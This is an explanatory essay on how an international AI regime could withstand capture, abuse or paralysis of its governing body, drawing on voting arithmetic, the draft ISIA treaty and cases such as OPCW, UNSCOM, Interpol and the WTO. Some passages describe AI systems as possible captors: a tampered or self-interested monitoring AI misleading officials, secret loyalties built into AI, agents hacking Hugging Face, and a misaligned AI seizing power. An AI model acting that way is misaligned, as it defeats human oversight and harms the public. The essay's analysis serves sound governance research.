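# How an international AI regime could survive the capture or abuse of its own governing body

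## Why a body that can stop dangerous AI could become dangerous itself

An international AI regime is a set of treaties, rules and institutions through which states would jointly govern the most powerful artificial intelligence. Proposals range from a scientific panel that advises governments to an agency that could order a data centre to shut down. No agency with that power exists. Supporters of one fear that somebody will build an AI system that escapes its developers' control or that criminals or armies use as a weapon, and that the harm will spread beyond the country that allowed it. But an agency that could stop anyone's AI project would hold a power that states, companies and ambitious individuals would want for themselves. Designers of such a regime therefore have to ask whether it would keep working if its governing body were captured or abused its power.

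### What a strong regime would do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of jobs an international body might take on. It could build scientific consensus or give poorer countries access to advanced systems. It could also set safety standards, help governments apply them, audit developers, issue licences, and "control AI inputs", which means managing or monitoring the models, data and hardware that go into dangerous systems. The paper treats control of inputs as something to explore in the longer term, with a serious drawback, since the same inputs have many harmless uses.

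A strong regime would combine these functions with the power to halt AI projects. It would track where advanced chips are, require a licence for any large training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data), and forbid some runs outright. It would also inspect data centres and shut down projects that broke the rules.

All of this depends on compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run advanced AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Unlike data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy and share, chips are physical objects that an authority can count and keep away from users. It can also measure the calculations they perform. Large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in one data centre that draws a great deal of electricity, so outsiders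 can detect it. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns, so a regime would have only a few places to watch.

The paper derives several possible mechanisms from these properties, though its contributors disagree about their merits. They include an international chip registry, mandatory reporting of large training runs by cloud companies, physical limits on how many chips an owner can network together, and remote enforcement through the hardware.

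Control of this kind weakens with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Those estimates date from 2023 or earlier, and the present rate may differ, but at that rate a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. To keep the same capability out of reach, a regime would have to keep lowering its threshold and watch more sites and owners, so its powers would have to grow even if nobody inside it wanted them to.

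### What governments had agreed by late 2026

By late November 2026 governments had not agreed to create a body that could stop dangerous AI. The closest thing to a request for one is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September with the names of 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission. The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The call proposes no power stronger than convening states. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee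 AI development* (2026). The call is not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Donald Trump stayed away and, in the same week, rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) recorded in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on the technology. His administration has preferred voluntary and bilateral arrangements. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

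The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, and the White House announced that they would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expect to exchange good practice on testing models before release and will set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use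 AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They should meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, though *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times) described continuing friction over AI chips.

On 9 November, France gathered governments and companies around a separate text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms for their models, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). One sentence of the text bears directly on institutional design,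 because in it the signatories accept that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That sentence appears in the version the Dutch government published, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The powers that would make an agency worth seizing still exist only on paper, so this is a reasonable time to think about seizure. States will find it easier to divide a power before they have given it to someone.

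### Capture, abuse and paralysis

An institution is captured when a state, company, faction, leader or AI system gains control of it and turns it from its stated purpose. It is abused when someone uses its legitimate powers for an improper end, which can happen with or without capture. For example, a director who orders an inspection to settle a personal grudge abuses the agency's power even if no outsider controls it, and vetting staff for foreign agents would not prevent this.

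A captor might make the agency overlook a dangerous project that it ought to halt (a missed stop) or halt a rival's harmless project (a false stop). Worst of all, the captor might take the chips and models the agency holds in custody and use them for its own project, while the agency's inspectors keep others out.

Paralysis looks like capture from outside, because in both cases a dangerous project goes ahead and the agency does nothing. But a paralysed agency has kept its purpose and lost only its ability to act. Its members may block one another's votes, withhold its funding, or leave it unclear who is responsible. In an October 2026 opinion article in IPS Journal, a former OECD chief of staff argued that no one is in charge when everyone is. The article's example was the UN Security Council's briefing on AI that September, where many members said the Council should not impinge on the work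 of other UN agencies.

Preventing capture and preventing paralysis require opposite changes to a body's rules. Members can free a paralysed body by removing vetoes, lowering majorities and letting officials act quickly. The same IPS Journal article cites the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, which uses a consensus-minus-one rule to approve country assessments so that one objector cannot block them. Members can protect a body from capture by requiring more signatures before it acts.

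A small calculation shows how tight the bind is. Suppose a council of nine has to vote before the agency may halt a project. If the rule demands seven votes, a captor must control seven members to force an improper halt, but only three to block a proper one. If the rule demands three votes, those numbers change places. In general, with *n* members and a threshold of *k* votes, a captor needs *k* members to force a halt and *n* − *k* + 1 to prevent one. The two figures always add up to *n* + 1. Moving the threshold therefore buys protection against one failure by giving up protection against the other, and no choice of *k* improves both. (Real councils have other defences, such as courts and time limits, but these work on the same single body.)

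### Five possible captors

A powerful member state is the most obvious candidate to capture the agency. It pays a large share of the budget, lends the experts, supplies the intelligence that inspectors rely on, and may host the agency's offices or computers. In AI, a great power can also restrict access to hardware. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, a measure that Global Times reported along with China's objections. A government that can do this on its own would considerably strengthen any joint body, and could threaten to withdraw its support.

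A bloc of states could take over the governing body by voting together, much as a single state could by applying pressure. The takeover would be hard to prove, because each decision would follow the rules. Rich countries might, for instance, set the licensing threshold just above what their own companies have already built and just below what latecomers need. Signatories to the Finnish–Norwegian call show some awareness of this danger, since they want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

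The institution's own leaders would not need an outside sponsor to take it over. Directors would see the registry of chips before anyone else, command the inspectors and perhaps be able to shut down data centres. Such a takeover might not begin with bad intentions, because a director who has used emergency powers well in one crisis can sincerely believe that the next one requires keeping them.

Companies capture regulators mostly through knowledge, because they understand their products better than officials do. This dependence is already visible in the UN Security Council. When the Council took up AI in September, it heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IPS Journal, the only speaker from outside industry, apart from the member countries' representatives, was the scientist Yoshua Bengio.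 A briefing is far from capture, but an agency that learned what a dangerous model looks like from the firms that build them would find it hard to tell one of those firms that it was wrong.

The last candidate is an AI system on which the institution relies. An agency that monitored the world's data centres would have more records than its staff could read, and would presumably use AI to sort them, test models and flag suspicious activity. If that system had aims of its own, or if an intruder had tampered with it, the officials could remain honest and in their posts but act on false information. There is no known case of an AI system capturing an institution, but the skills required are less hypothetical than they were. Aguirre recalls that AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026.

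These captors can also work together or through one another. A state might act through a company it controls, and a director through an AI system that follows only his instructions.

### Why the captor might need few accomplices

When an industry captures an ordinary regulator, the result is higher prices, dirtier water or unsafe products. These harms are serious, but journalists can usually still expose them, courts can overrule the regulator, and a new government can replace its managers. International bodies have also often been captured or misused without anything close to tyranny resulting.

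*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason to expect worse in this case. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will carry out orders and a workforce that keeps the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. Many coups have failed because enough people refused. If AI systems can do the soldiers' and officials' work, a refusal is much less of an obstacle to the plotters.

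The report describes several ways this could happen. The head of a government or company might replace staff who are loyal to the law with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone might build a secret loyalty into AI systems, which would pass their tests, spread through the army and administration, and later serve a hidden master. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy.

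For an international body, the last route becomes the most worrying, because a strong regime could create sole access by design. If it forbids advanced training everywhere else and also runs a joint project (an option discussed by both Ho and colleagues and Sastry and colleagues), one organisation holds the best AI in the world. Whoever controlled that organisation would have that AI and the legal authority to stop others from catching up.

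There are good objections to this argument. It assumes AI that can replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, and how close that is remains disputed. An international agency also has no army or population, so a rogue director would still face states that have both. And an agency that only inspects and halts projects, without building or storing advanced AI, has much less to steal. These objections limit the danger but don't remove it. The one about armies fails if the captor is a great power, and a captor that just wanted to hold others back while its own project continued would need only the agency's power to halt projects.

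A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, also worries that people who seize power with AI would make it easy for a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, to take power for itself. They would have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure, and they could not easily use other humans to watch it. The commenter grants that if the AI handed the power back, this would be some evidence that alignment was working, but it would be a dangerous way to find out.

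Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute, but they list the centralisation and concentration of power among its risks. An oppressive government that monopolised the chip registry and the remote controls could decide who else in the world was allowed advanced AI, without posting guards at data centres. The guardrails they recommend include leaving small-scale computing alone, using compute controls only for risks that justify action in advance, and attaching legal and procedural safeguards to every control. These would limit what anyone who captured the governing body would gain, but they cannot remove the power to halt large projects, because the regime exists to hold that power.

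### The dilemma, and one answer to it

The power a governing body needs to stop violators also makes it worth seizing. Most of the difficulties that Ho and colleagues list for an AI governance body are problems of weakness, namely getting states to join and keeping up with fast-changing risks. Each remedy, whether a bigger budget, more intrusive inspection or quicker decisions, also gives others more reason to seize the body.

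One response is to accept a weaker body. Another is to keep it strong and bind it with voting rules, courts and expiry dates, though such limits fail if whoever captures the body also controls the people who apply them. A third is redundant enforcement, in which two or more parties can each halt a violation without the others' help. For example, a 2026 proposal called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) would give both a central institution and every member state the means to halt AI projects. If a great power then captured the institution to shield its own project, the other members could still stop that project.

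In the council of nine example, adding a second enforcer gets around the fixed sum on one side only. It makes preventing a halt harder, because a captor must disable both enforcers, but a captor who wants to force a halt can corrupt whichever is easier. Redundant enforcement therefore guards against missed stops and makes false stops more likely, and its appeal depends on how one weighs the two. Somebody who thinks a single missed stop could be irreversible, while a false stop delays a company by some months and costs it a good deal of money, will want several enforcers able to order a halt. There is much less reason to want this if one doubts the catastrophe or expects governments to use the power against their commercial rivals.

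## How international bodies have been captured, misused or starved

There is no international AI agency to study, but states have competed for decades over bodies with comparable jobs. Some send inspectors into sensitive sites, and others circulate arrest requests or rule on whether a government has broken a treaty. Their history shows how a state can get a missed stop or a false stop without openly taking over the body.

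### Removing the director

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the treaty that bans these weapons. José Bustani of Brazil became its first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his term by acclamation until May 2005. By February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, wanted him to resign. American officials accused him of managing finances poorly, being secretive and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that they really wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, and that OPCW inspections there would have weakened the case for war.

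The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records the votes. In March 2002 the United States put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, 5 voted against and 18 abstained, leaving it well short of the required two-thirds of all Council members. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a seat. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

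Fewer than half of the states present voted to dismiss him. The motion still passed because the Conference required two-thirds of the yes and no votes, and abstentions did not count. It would have failed again under the Council's rule. A state can therefore sometimes remove a director without persuading a majority, if it can find a forum where reluctant governments can abstain without blocking the result.

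Bustani took his case to the tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that judges could not review. In July 2003 the tribunal rejected that argument and set the dismissal aside. It called the stated reasons "extremely vague" and found that Bustani had received no procedural guarantee. The judges reasoned that if member states could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked, its officials would be exposed to political pressure. They awarded him his pay up to May 2005, less any severance, and 50,000 euros in moral damages. Bustani had also claimed that Washington threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal did not rule on that claim, but it said that the Conference "felt bound" to act at the insistent request of the United States.

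A scholarly *Casenote* on the judgment says that, on one reading, the tribunal took the law in a new direction by reviewing an act of an organisation's highest political body. But the head of an organisation is more than an ordinary employee, so other courts may not follow the tribunal's approach.

The judgment came almost 15 months after the dismissal. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and a successor already held it. Such a delay would be too long for an AI agency. At the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance would fall to about a quarter in 15 months. If a director were dismissed just before halting a project, the project could finish long before the director won in court.

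A treaty could require the hearing to take place before the dismissal takes effect, which the tribunal's reasoning supports. It could also give the agency a reserve large enough to survive a year without its biggest contributor. But a director who cannot be removed is also dangerous, because the director could be the one who captures the agency. The treaty would have to allow removal for misconduct but not because a state dislikes an inspection, and states will often disagree about which of these is the real reason.

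### Hiding a spy operation inside an inspection

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had a different weakness, because it depended on governments for equipment and skilled staff. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq had given up its long-range missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq hid what it could, and the inspectors looked for ways to find it.

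Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine, proposed in 1995 that Israeli intelligence supply the inspectors with radio scanners. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved the plan in 1996, according to a news report reposted by CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions on Iraq. Inspectors soon intercepted messages from Iraq's security services. Ekeus said he told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the intercepts might also help track Saddam Hussein.

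UNSCOM knew about that operation and had a purpose for it. Gellman (1999), in the Washington Post of 2 March, described another operation, which American intelligence services ran through UNSCOM for three years without its knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that in 1996 UNSCOM needed equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. The American technicians who installed and ran this equipment hid antennas in it that picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units.

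When the first stories appeared in January 1999, American officials told Time magazine that they had spied only to help the inspectors. That defence fits the scanners fairly well but not the antennas, which by Gellman's account gave UNSCOM no benefit.

These revelations came after UNSCOM's inspections had already ended. Iraq had stopped cooperating during 1998, and the inspectors had left in December, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country. An article published by the Federation of American Scientists (1999) argued that the revelations "ultimately killed UNSCOM", but the chronology suggests a more limited effect. The revelations confirmed an accusation that Iraq had made for years and made it much harder for anyone to argue that UNSCOM should return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, with France, Russia and China abstaining,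 as the Washington Institute recounts. UNMOVIC put its inspectors on the UN payroll instead of borrowing them from governments, but they did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

The United States was also worse off without inspectors in Iraq. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (August 2000) quoted a CIA report that it was difficult for the UN or the US to assess Iraq's programmes accurately without access on the ground. The CIA thought Iraq might be hiding up to 6,000 chemical weapons. American teams that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles.

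An AI agency would face the same temptation, with more valuable information at stake. Its inspectors would carry measuring devices into data centres that held trade secrets and perhaps military models. A state that built those devices could use them to copy a rival's work or to learn which buildings to bomb. A state that suspected such spying would have a defensible reason to shut the inspectors out, whether or not it was also hiding something. If a single hidden antenna were found, the agency could lose its access everywhere.

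### Using lawful powers against opponents

Interpol passes requests between the police forces of its 196 member countries but cannot arrest anyone itself. A red notice asks all of them to locate and arrest a person, while a diffusion goes only to the countries that the requesting state chooses. Interpol's constitution forbids it to intervene in political, military, religious or racial matters, but a government that wants to punish a critic can accuse him of fraud in its request.

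Interpol has tried to prevent this. In 2016 it created a task force to review notices and diffusions, and its members adopted a new statute for the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF), which decides complaints from people whose data Interpol holds. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol required its headquarters to approve every notice and diffusion from Moscow. Three months later it extended the controls to messages from Russian police.

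In January 2026 the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose published findings from leaked Interpol files. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* reports that headquarters blocked 14 Russian requests between January and April 2024, seven of which targeted judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The filter therefore caught some flagrant cases, but Interpol's commission also received 194 complaints about Russian requests in 2024, and close to half of the files broke Interpol's rules. Over ten years, at least 700 people wanted by Russia complained and at least 400 succeeded, according to figures relayed in the Free Russia Forum's *Interpol Shared Travel Data of Russians Living Abroad with Russia* (2026).

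Successful challenges to Interpol requests often came too late to prevent harm. Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian theatre director, spent 35 days in an Italian jail on a Russian request that Interpol later removed as political. Igor Pestrikov, a businessman, waited seven months for Interpol's review commission to cancel a diffusion, an alert that one country sends directly to others, and could not leave France for nearly two years.

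Interpol also runs a messaging system through which one country's police can write directly to another's. While Moscow was under special controls, its bureau used this system to ask Turkey about Gleb Karakulov, a defector from President Putin's security service, and received detailed information. An internal memo of January 2025 still described "flagrant violations". JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* and Disclose report that Interpol nevertheless relaxed some of the controls afterwards.

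Official figures cover every country, but they are harder to interpret. The commission received a record 2,586 admissible requests in 2024 and found that about 60% of the data it examined in deletion cases broke the rules, according to McHenry and Kamara's *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (2025). The commission mostly sees notices that somebody contests, so the 60% figure can't be applied to all notices. It removed at least 322 notices that year, less than 0.4% of the roughly 86,000 that were active. That share may understate the abuse, because people who can't afford a lawyer or don't know that a notice exists rarely complain, and Interpol publishes fewer than a tenth of its active red notices.

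The share of examined data that complied with the rules rose from 26% in 2022 to 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2024, according to Grossman Young & Hammond's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF*. McHenry, who chairs the commission, attributes part of the rise to police bureaus answering its questions more often. The commission had previously found against many bureaus because they didn't reply at all, so better paperwork may account for much of the improvement.

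Then in November 2025 Interpol's General Assembly amended the commission's statute. Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026), in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute*, regard the changes as partly a step backwards. The commission may now examine the direct messaging system only if it learns of a possible violation or a recipient gives it access. Countries send more than 28 million messages a year through Interpol's network, and the leaked files had included direct messages, including Moscow's enquiry about Karakulov. The commission must also wait for Interpol's secretariat to finish any compliance review of its own before acting on a complaint, and the secretariat has no firm deadline. Bromund and colleagues welcome one change, a 45-day limit for the secretariat to tell the commission whether it holds data on a person, since some replies in 2024 took up to six months.

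Defence lawyers who welcomed the earlier reforms still find the procedure unfair. In *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), the European Criminal Bar Association objects that applicants usually learn what the accusing state told the commission only when they receive the decision, too late to reply. All seven seats on the commission were due for election at the General Assembly in Hong Kong, which ended on 3 December 2026. The host government's *INTERPOL assembly closes in HK* (2026) lists resolutions on fugitives, child victims, AI-enabled crime and standards for national bureaus, but none on complaints.

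On this evidence, the reforms reduced the crudest misuse but still left determined states many ways to abuse the system. Tip-offs to an AI agency could be misused in the same way. Suppose a government reports that a foreign company is training a forbidden model, and the agency suspends the company's data centre while it investigates. Even if the accusation is false, the accuser has delayed the company by months. Checking first would prevent this, but a dangerous run might finish during the check. A less risky remedy is to punish states that repeatedly make false accusations. The barrister Ben Keith similarly says in 5SAH's *Ben Keith provides insight on Russia's misuse of Interpol's wanted list* (2026) that persistent abusers of Interpol should lose access for a time. Whoever reviews the agency's orders would also need their own access to its records, or the agency could delay reviews by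 answering late.

### Starving a court of judges

A state can disable an institution without giving it improper orders, for example by blocking appointments to it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes in two stages. A panel rules first, and the losing government may appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. The WTO fills vacancies by consensus, so any one government can stop an appointment. The United States began blocking appointments in the 2010s, and on 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ran out. Since then the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals.

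Under the rules, a government that loses a case can use this vacancy to block the ruling. Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to an empty court stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Governments had made 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the previous year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

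On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members, proposed that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such proposal, and it failed like the others (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

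The US government sees its blockade of appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body as a response to abuse. It argues that the body created obligations that governments had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whether or not those examples are sound, member states need some way to restrain a court that exceeds its powers, and blocking appointments is one of the few they have. But a state can starve an honest body in the same way, so outsiders cannot tell from the act alone whether the body was captured.

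The damage to trade law is serious but incomplete. In *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, the trade lawyer Simon Lester wrote that governments had appealed most panel reports to an appeals body that could not hear them. More recent figures are somewhat better. In March 2026 the WTO's director-general said that members had brought 22 new disputes in two years, accepted panel reports in five without appeal, and settled eight others among themselves (WTO, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). Sixty-one members had joined the MPIA, a substitute appeal system based on arbitration, which had resolved two appeals.

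The substitute is a modest example of a backup that survives the loss of the main institution. But it binds only those who join, and the United States has not joined. A backup enforcer for AI would have the same gap if it needed the consent of the state it was meant to restrain.

The appointment rule would be easier to fix. An AI treaty could let inspectors and judges stay in office until someone replaces them, so that a blocked appointment would not leave the post vacant. Some legal scholars argue that WTO members could already appoint judges by majority vote in a different WTO body, the General Council. Members have not done so, partly because many value their ability to block decisions.

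### Vetoing the investigation

Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto its resolutions. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty, and the Council promised in Resolution 2118 to impose measures if Syria broke its commitments. In 2015 the Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team run by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed some attacks on Syrian government forces and others on Islamic State.

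Russia was Syria's ally and had a veto. On 28 February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the attacks, though nine of the Council's 15 members voted for them. On 24 October, two days before the investigators were due to report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The vote was 11 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. Russia said it was premature to renew the mandate before seeing the report, and later objected that the investigators had not visited the site. Russia vetoed two more attempts to renew it in November, including a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension that had 12 votes, and the team ceased to exist.

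Other states then bypassed the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify perpetrators. The Conference decided by a two-thirds majority, so a powerful state could not veto the move as it could in the Council. Under the same rule, the Conference had dismissed Bustani 16 years earlier in a vote organised by another powerful state. In its first report, in April 2020, the OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but the Security Council still imposed no sanctions for the attacks.

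Great powers would probably demand a similar veto over an AI agency. Vetoes were in dispute in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal got around them with a "snapback" that restored sanctions unless the Council voted otherwise. The Syrian case suggests that designers should at least keep fact-finding separate from punishment, so that inspectors could publish what they knew even if a permanent member blocked sanctions against an ally.

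### A body that held out

International bodies have also contradicted powerful members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known example. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States claimed that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear weapons programme, citing documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger and Iraq's imports of aluminium tubes. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. His staff had compared their form, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government. He added that the tubes were probably not for enriching uranium, and that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme.

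Vice-President Dick Cheney publicly said that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began on 20 March. A later American search confirmed the agency's judgement. In 2005 Washington opposed a third term for ElBaradei but gave way when it failed to gather enough support.

So a great power does not always get its way, even against a body it helps to fund. ElBaradei's character probably mattered, but the IAEA also had inspectors on the ground and enough expertise to check the information it received, whereas UNSCOM had relied on others for surveillance and intelligence. ElBaradei's prominence may also have protected him, since by 2005 it was clear that he had been right about Iraq.

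The IAEA kept control of its findings, but it could not stop the war, and the United States did not need its permission. Governments could not simply ignore an AI agency that could switch off a company's data centres, so it would presumably come under heavier pressure than the IAEA did. The episode is awkward for supporters of redundant enforcement, because in 2003 the international body judged the evidence correctly and the states that acted without it got the facts wrong.

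### What the cases share

Each of these states exploited a single point on which the organisation depended, such as one official's job, a piece of relay equipment or a vacant seat, without taking over the whole organisation. In most cases the state used powers that the rules gave it, though the secret antennas are the clear exception.

The typical failures of these bodies also fit the arithmetic of voting thresholds. In the WTO and the Security Council, one state can block a decision that nearly everyone else supports, so the typical failure is inaction, which in AI would be a missed stop. By contrast, any one of Interpol's 196 members can start a request, and the typical failure is that police arrest the wrong person, which in AI would be a false stop.

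Repairs were slow in every case. Bustani waited almost 15 months for his judgment, and Iraq went nearly four years without UN weapons inspections. The Appellate Body has not functioned for seven years. States replaced the Syrian investigators' mandate faster, in about seven months, because they could turn to an existing institution where the veto did not apply.

Five failures and one success are a small sample, chosen because they became public. Quiet captures may never come to light, and people write little about the many inspections that go well. The culprits were all governments, mainly those of the United States and Russia, so we can learn little from these cases about what a company, an ambitious director or an AI system would do.

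Interpol is the closest precedent for the proposals that would let every member state halt an AI project. Some members would probably use that power against rivals, so the regime would need a way to reverse a wrongful halt much faster than Interpol withdraws a wrongful notice.

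## Voting rules, emergency powers and other limits inside the institution

José Bustani lost his post at the OPCW in a vote in which abstentions were not counted. He would have kept it under the stricter voting rule of the OPCW's Executive Council. An AI agency's founding treaty would contain many such rules, and anyone who wanted to capture the agency would have to get past them first.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is detailed enough to test. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to enforce the ban. The drafters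 offer the text as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law, so experienced treaty lawyers would probably close some of its gaps.

### A council without a veto

The ISIA would have three organs, copied from the OPCW. Every member state has one vote in the Conference of the Parties, which sets general policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the Executive Council's 15 members. These ten serve two-year terms, with half elected each year and a balance between regions. The other five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). A Director-General runs the Technical Secretariat, whose staff track chips, monitor data centres and review training runs. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her by a two-thirds vote.

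The great powers get permanent seats on this Council but no veto. Under its rules, Russia alone could not have ended the UN's inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria.

Staggered elections slow a takeover. A bloc that starts with no supporters on the Council can win at most five seats in its first year, and it needs eight to be sure of a majority. If the bloc includes three permanent members, however, it can reach eight by winning all five seats in a single election.

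The Council needs two-thirds of its members, or ten, present to make any decision. Changes to the technical rules need a majority of members "present and voting", so if only ten attend, six can pass a change. The other four could prevent this by walking out and breaking the quorum, unless the rules count attendance only once. The draft doesn't define "present and voting". In the UN General Assembly, members who abstain do not count as voting, and under that definition a change could pass by two votes to one with seven abstentions.

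The draft gives two versions of the rule for approving a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Article III requires "a majority", while Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means 8 of all 15 members, however many attend. If 12 members attended and approved an inspection by seven votes to five, the government concerned could cite Article X to refuse the inspectors entry, even though its accusers could call the vote valid under Article III. The two-thirds vote for recalling the Director-General is similarly unclear, since it could mean ten votes if the whole Council is counted or as few as seven if only the members present at a bare quorum are.

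The quorum also gives a captor an easier way to block decisions. In a council of 15 that decides by eight votes, a captor should need eight members either to pass a decision or to block one. But if six members stay away, the remaining nine fall short of the quorum of ten and cannot meet. If the same six attended and voted no, they could lose by nine votes to six. The five permanent members could not block a meeting on their own, because the ten elected members make a quorum, but they would need only one elected member to stay away with them.

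A boycott does not have to stop a body from acting. In 1950 the Security Council recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. If too few members attended a meeting, an AI treaty could let a second one go ahead a day later with whoever came, while still requiring eight votes for anything important. Six members could then no longer stop an inspection by staying away if eight others wanted it.

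The treaty could also let a challenge inspection go ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. The idea of challenge inspections was taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but without the Convention's voting rule, under which an inspection requested by one state goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. With that rule in a council of 15, a captor would need 12 votes to protect a violator. The drawback is that any government could send inspectors into a rival's data centres to harass it or to look for secrets. It is hard to tell how serious this would be, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

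Even after the ISIA's Council approved an inspection, the inspected state would have some control over it, because both that state and the state that requested it must approve the team's members. This protects against spies hidden among the inspectors, as happened with UNSCOM in Iraq. It also lets a violator object to one inspector after another while it clears the building, although it must grant access within 24 hours and officials may search departing vehicles.

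### Thirty days of emergency power

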